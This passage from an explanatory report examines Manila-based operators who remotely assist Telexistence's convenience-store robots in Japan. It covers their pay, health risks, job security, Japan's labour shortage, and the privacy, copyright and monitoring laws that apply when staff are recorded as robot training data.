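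A Tokyo shop worker on the minimum wage earns between four and a half and nearly six times as much as the operators. Paying sixty operators costs $15,000 to $18,900 a month, or $50 to $63 for each of 300 robots. Paying sixty people Tokyo's minimum wage would cost about $85,000 a month, or $283 per robot. Neither figure includes managers, office rent or Astro's profit.

How much operators' wages matter to the business depends on how much work a robot saves. If a robot saves a shop one hour of work a day, it saves about $245 a month at Tokyo's minimum wage, which is less than Tokyo-based operators alone would cost. With operators in Manila, at least $180 a month would be left to pay for the robot. The business may well depend on low wages abroad until each operator can look after more robots.

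### Headsets and job security

Outsource Accelerator lists cybersickness among the risks of the job. Cybersickness is a form of motion sickness that can occur when a headset shows movement the wearer doesn't feel, and it can cause nausea, dizziness and headaches. The summary doesn't include the number of operators who get it.

The risk probably depends on the job. An operator who carries out ten two-minute rescues in a shift wears the headset for 20 minutes, while someone who records demonstrations may wear one for most of the day. Tesla operators in headsets and motion-capture suits have steered robots for seven-hour shifts and reported neck and back pain, according to DigiconAsia. A 2018 Philippine safety law requires employers to tell workers about hazards and lets workers refuse a task that puts them in imminent danger, but it sets no limit on time in a headset.

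The operators' prospects are uncertain because Telexistence expects its robots to need less and less of their help. The Philippine Labor Code offers some protection. An employer that dismisses people because of labour-saving devices or redundancy must give them and the labour department a month's notice, and pay them at least one month's wages for each year of service. An operator earning $315 a month who was dismissed after three years would be owed at least $945.

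However, Astro wouldn't owe this payment if it closed because of serious losses, which could happen if it lost its main customer. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) described Astro's partnership with Telexistence as exclusive. If Astro still works only for Telexistence, it can't move operators to another company's robots when demand falls.

### Does Japan lack shop workers?

Telexistence justifies its robots by pointing to Japan's shrinking working-age population. The company says it is hard to keep shops always open and shelves always full with human labour alone. Juan Paolo Villonco, Astro's founder in Manila, also told Rest of World that it's hard to find people in Japan to stack shelves.

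Official figures show that the number of people aged 15 to 64 in Japan fell from about 87 million in 1995 to fewer than 74 million in 2024. The government's population institute projects that it will fall to about 62 million by 2040. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* that the total population will fall by almost 11 million by then, which agrees with the institute's projection. The plan for 10 million robots would add nearly one for every person lost.

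Convenience stores have been short of staff for years. In a survey by Japan's economy ministry in the 2018 financial year, 61% of store owners said they did not have enough workers, up from 22% four years earlier. The working-age population has continued to fall since then, and in 2024 Japan had about 125 job openings for every 100 applicants.

A labour shortage also depends on the wage. Villonco says that if you find someone willing to do the work, "it's going to be very expensive". Shops could attract more applicants by paying more, but many franchise owners say they can't afford to. The robots therefore both fill vacancies and hold down labour costs, so supporters and critics are largely describing the same saving.

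Immigration is the other way to fill the jobs. Japan had a record 2.3 million foreign workers in October 2024, but the visa it created in 2019 for sectors short of labour hasn't covered convenience-store work. Foreign students may work in the shops for up to 28 hours a week during term. For many Filipinos, the only realistic way to stack shelves in Tokyo is to control a robot from Manila, which gives them neither a Japanese wage nor the right to live in Japan.

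#### More time for customers

FamilyMart told the advertising-industry magazine AdverTimes (2026) that it wants to use some of the saved restocking time to serve customers, so that they don't have to wait at the till. The plan makes sense because even shops with self-checkouts, of which there are many, need staff to handle purchases such as alcohol and tobacco, and someone restocking drinks in the chilled room can't do that.

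FamilyMart doesn't fully control how shops use the time the robot saves. Franchise owners pay the wages in their shops, and an owner with small profits may prefer to cut a shift. To test the promise of better service, FamilyMart could compare staff hours and waiting times in pilot shops before and after the robot arrived, because a saving in restocking time alone doesn't show whether service improved.

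The robots also create some jobs in Japan. In its announcement of the national rollout, Telexistence advertises for mechanics to install and repair the robots and for staff to support customers. These jobs have to be near the shops, so Telexistence can't move them to Manila.

### Cheap labour or a new kind of job?

Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a think tank in Manila, sees the operators' work as part of a "race to the bottom" in which IT firms look for cheap labour. The pay figures support the claim that the labour is cheap, but they don't show that conditions are getting worse. Showing that would require pay figures for the same job over several years.

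Villonco told Manila Bulletin that the partnership could bring many technology jobs to the Philippines. The operators learn to handle robots, and their pay is similar to that of a common local alternative. It is unclear whether the experience leads to better jobs. If operators who watch 50 robots can only be promoted to supervising other operators, few will benefit.

In Slashdot's summary of the report, a University of Michigan professor calls the combination of automation and offshoring a "double whammy" for workers in rich countries. A shop assistant in Tokyo could have to compete with both a robot and the person in Manila who takes over when it fails. The effect must be small so far, because 60 operators are very few for an industry with more than 50,000 shops. The larger risk for Japanese staff may be that employers feel less pressure to raise wages.

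Offshoring also changes which country's law protects the worker. Tokyo's minimum wage applies to people who work in Tokyo, so it doesn't cover someone in a Manila office who controls a robot to move a bottle in a Tokyo store. ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* cites the case as raising new questions about outsourcing and jurisdiction.

### Are the operators training their replacements?

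Telexistence and Physical Intelligence use the operators' recordings to make the robots more independent, so the operators are in a sense training their replacements. None of the accounts mentions the operators getting a bonus or a share of the proceeds.

The number of operators has nevertheless grown. Astro had more than 30 employees in December 2023 and about 60 in October 2025. In an undated advertisement, *Robot Operator*, Astro Robotics seeks more people for Manila and says it serves over 100 shops with TX GHOST robots, with plans for hundreds more.

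We can't tell from this growth whether each robot needs fewer people than before. In 2025 Astro had about one employee for every five robots. The ratio was the same in December 2023 if 150 robots were working then. If there were only 100, each employee had about three robots, so the ratio has since improved, but if there were 200, it has worsened. The figure of up to 50 robots per operator doesn't help, because it describes one person's load at a given moment and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

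The total number of jobs will depend on whether the number of robots grows faster than their need for help falls. If 3,000 shops had a robot, each of Astro's 60 employees would have to cover 50 robots instead of five, counting all shifts. With a robot in every FamilyMart, each employee would have to cover 275. So the rollout could create jobs for several years even if the robots improve quickly.

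Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, expects a lasting "hybrid workforce" of people, robots and AI. This seems plausible, since even a very reliable robot will occasionally face something new and have a mishap. But a hybrid workforce could employ very few people if one person could look after, say, 5,000 robots.

Many companies, including the home-robot maker 1X, describe remote operation as temporary, according to ABI Research. Telexistence more cautiously forecasts that its robots will need less help over time, but that too gives operators no reason to expect a long career in the job.

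### Demonstration work in other countries

The market for this work is growing with the number of robots. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and about 70% went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres, according to the market-research firm IDC (cited in Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). These figures don't show how many of the robots collect data, but each one that learns from demonstrations needs someone to steer it.

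China made about 95% of those humanoids, and its robot industry is mobilising large numbers of people to collect data (Zhou, 2026, *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*). At IO-AI Tech, a startup near Shenzhen, workers wear headsets and motion-tracking gear to steer humanoids meant for factories and convenience stores. *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job* (University of Georgia), a reporter's account of the company, describes this as a new kind of blue-collar work. It resembles Telexistence's till recordings, except that it may involve the operator's whole body.

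Tesla's operators have earned $25 to $48 an hour, according to DigiconAsia. Astro's operators in Manila earn about $1.44 to $1.82 an hour, assuming a 40-hour week. The lowest Tesla rate is more than 13 times the highest Manila rate. The jobs differ, since Tesla's operators record movements in a suit for hours at a time and Astro's mainly watch robots. But the pay gap gives companies a strong reason to hire operators in lower-wage countries, away from the robots, when they can.

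Video of people's own hands doesn't require a robot, so almost anyone with a camera can make it. Hadid (2026) reports in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* that people across India earn money by filming themselves doing household chores. Komando (2026) reports in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* that a staffing app better known for supplying line cooks pays people in the United States to wear a camera while they do chores.

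Competition between countries could push down pay for this work, because a video of someone washing a cup is easy to send abroad. But buyers have a reason to pay for recordings made in richer countries. A robot for American kitchens needs recordings of American sinks and dishwashers, and a till robot needs recordings of the packaging in the shops where it will work.

Remote operators of 1X's robots can see into customers' homes. To protect customers' privacy, the company uses face-blurring, off-limits areas and customer-approved connection times. Researchers quoted by DigiconAsia argue that these measures don't remove the risks. People who film chores at home to train robots may also record family members who never agreed to it.

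### When employers film their own staff

A shop could also fit its own staff with cameras and use their normal work as training data. Owens repeats HRD's advice that employers should treat this as workplace monitoring and agree in writing who owns the footage, whether staff are paid for it, and whether managers can use it in appraisals. This advice is sensible because the law in most places covers only some of these issues.

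#### Notice and consent

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any recording that an employer can link to a person. This can include a video that shows only hands, if the employer knows who wore the camera, or a file of robot movements stored under an operator's name. The employer needs a legal basis and must tell staff what it will do with the data. It must also assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to be high-risk.

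Consent is a weak legal basis for using workers' data. According to the European regulators' guidance, workers can rarely refuse their employer freely, because they may fear the consequences. Employers are therefore more likely to rely on a "legitimate interest", which they have to weigh against the workers' rights. They can use security-camera footage to train a robot only if that purpose is compatible with the one it was recorded for or has its own legal basis.

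Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information depends more on the stated purpose. An employer must specify how it will use personal information and tell people or publish the purpose. It doesn't normally need consent to film staff for that purpose, but it does to use the footage for anything else. Giving the footage to another company or sending it abroad also requires consent, with some exceptions. Japan's regulator advises employers to write rules for monitoring staff, but describes consulting the union only as desirable.

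In the Philippines, the Data Privacy Act of 2012 requires employers to be open about how they process personal data, have a legitimate purpose and collect no more than they need. Consent is one of several legal bases for processing. Workers can ask to see their data, object to its use and claim damages. The act largely exempts data that a company lawfully collected from residents of another country and processes in the Philippines. If an operator in Manila sees a shop worker in Tokyo through the robot's cameras, the shop worker must therefore rely mainly on Japanese law.

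No general federal law in the United States requires private employers to ask staff before filming them without sound. Federal wiretapping law protects conversations, so a camera that records speech raises more legal problems than a silent one. Some state laws add protections. California gives employees of larger companies the right to know what data their employer collects and, within limits, to have it deleted.

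Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of a person's hand or face geometry, and employers there can make that consent a condition of the job. It is uncertain whether a headset's ordinary hand tracking counts as such a scan, since the software may follow a hand's position without identifying whose hand it is.

#### Ownership and pay

Privacy laws give people rights over their data, but they don't give workers ownership of the footage. Copyright may apply to a video, and in the United States the employer owns the copyright in what employees create as part of their jobs. Under Philippine law, the employer owns work that results from an employee's regular duties, unless they agree otherwise, and the employee owns work made outside those duties.

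An operator hired to record demonstrations would therefore have little claim to them in the Philippines. A shop assistant hired for other work and then given a camera might have a better claim, if the footage is creative enough for copyright to apply. Even then, copyright would cover the video and not the skill it shows. American law expressly excludes methods and procedures from copyright, so a worker can't copyright a good way to open a plastic bag.

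Wage laws require employers to pay for the hours people work, but the privacy and copyright laws described here don't require extra pay for training a robot. If a shop assistant wears a camera through an eight-hour shift, the employer can get eight hours of training data for the ordinary wage. It may then sell the recordings, as Telexistence plans to do with demonstrations made to order. An agreement could give staff a fixed payment for each hour recorded, or a share of any sale.

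#### Appraisals and deletion

The same footage can show a manager which operators work slowly or drop things. In the EU, the AI Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, with rules that take effect in stages. A program that only removes bad recordings from a dataset may fall outside that category, but it could fall within it if the employer uses the results to rate operators. The trial's AI reviewer did not reliably distinguish blue blocks from purple ones, so it could have marked down an operator who picked up the right block.

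Workers' representatives have some influence over monitoring in a few places. German works councils have a say over technical devices that can monitor behaviour or performance. In the United States, employers whose workers have a union generally have to bargain over hidden cameras. People who film chores through an app may have no union and no employer, but a new EU directive gives people who work through digital platforms some protection from automated monitoring. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

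A worker who leaves may want their recordings deleted. The GDPR allows this in some cases, but it doesn't specify what should happen to a model already trained on them. Deleting a video doesn't change the model's parameters, and retraining a large model without one person's recordings could be expensive. A written agreement could at least require the company to exclude those recordings when it trains the next version.
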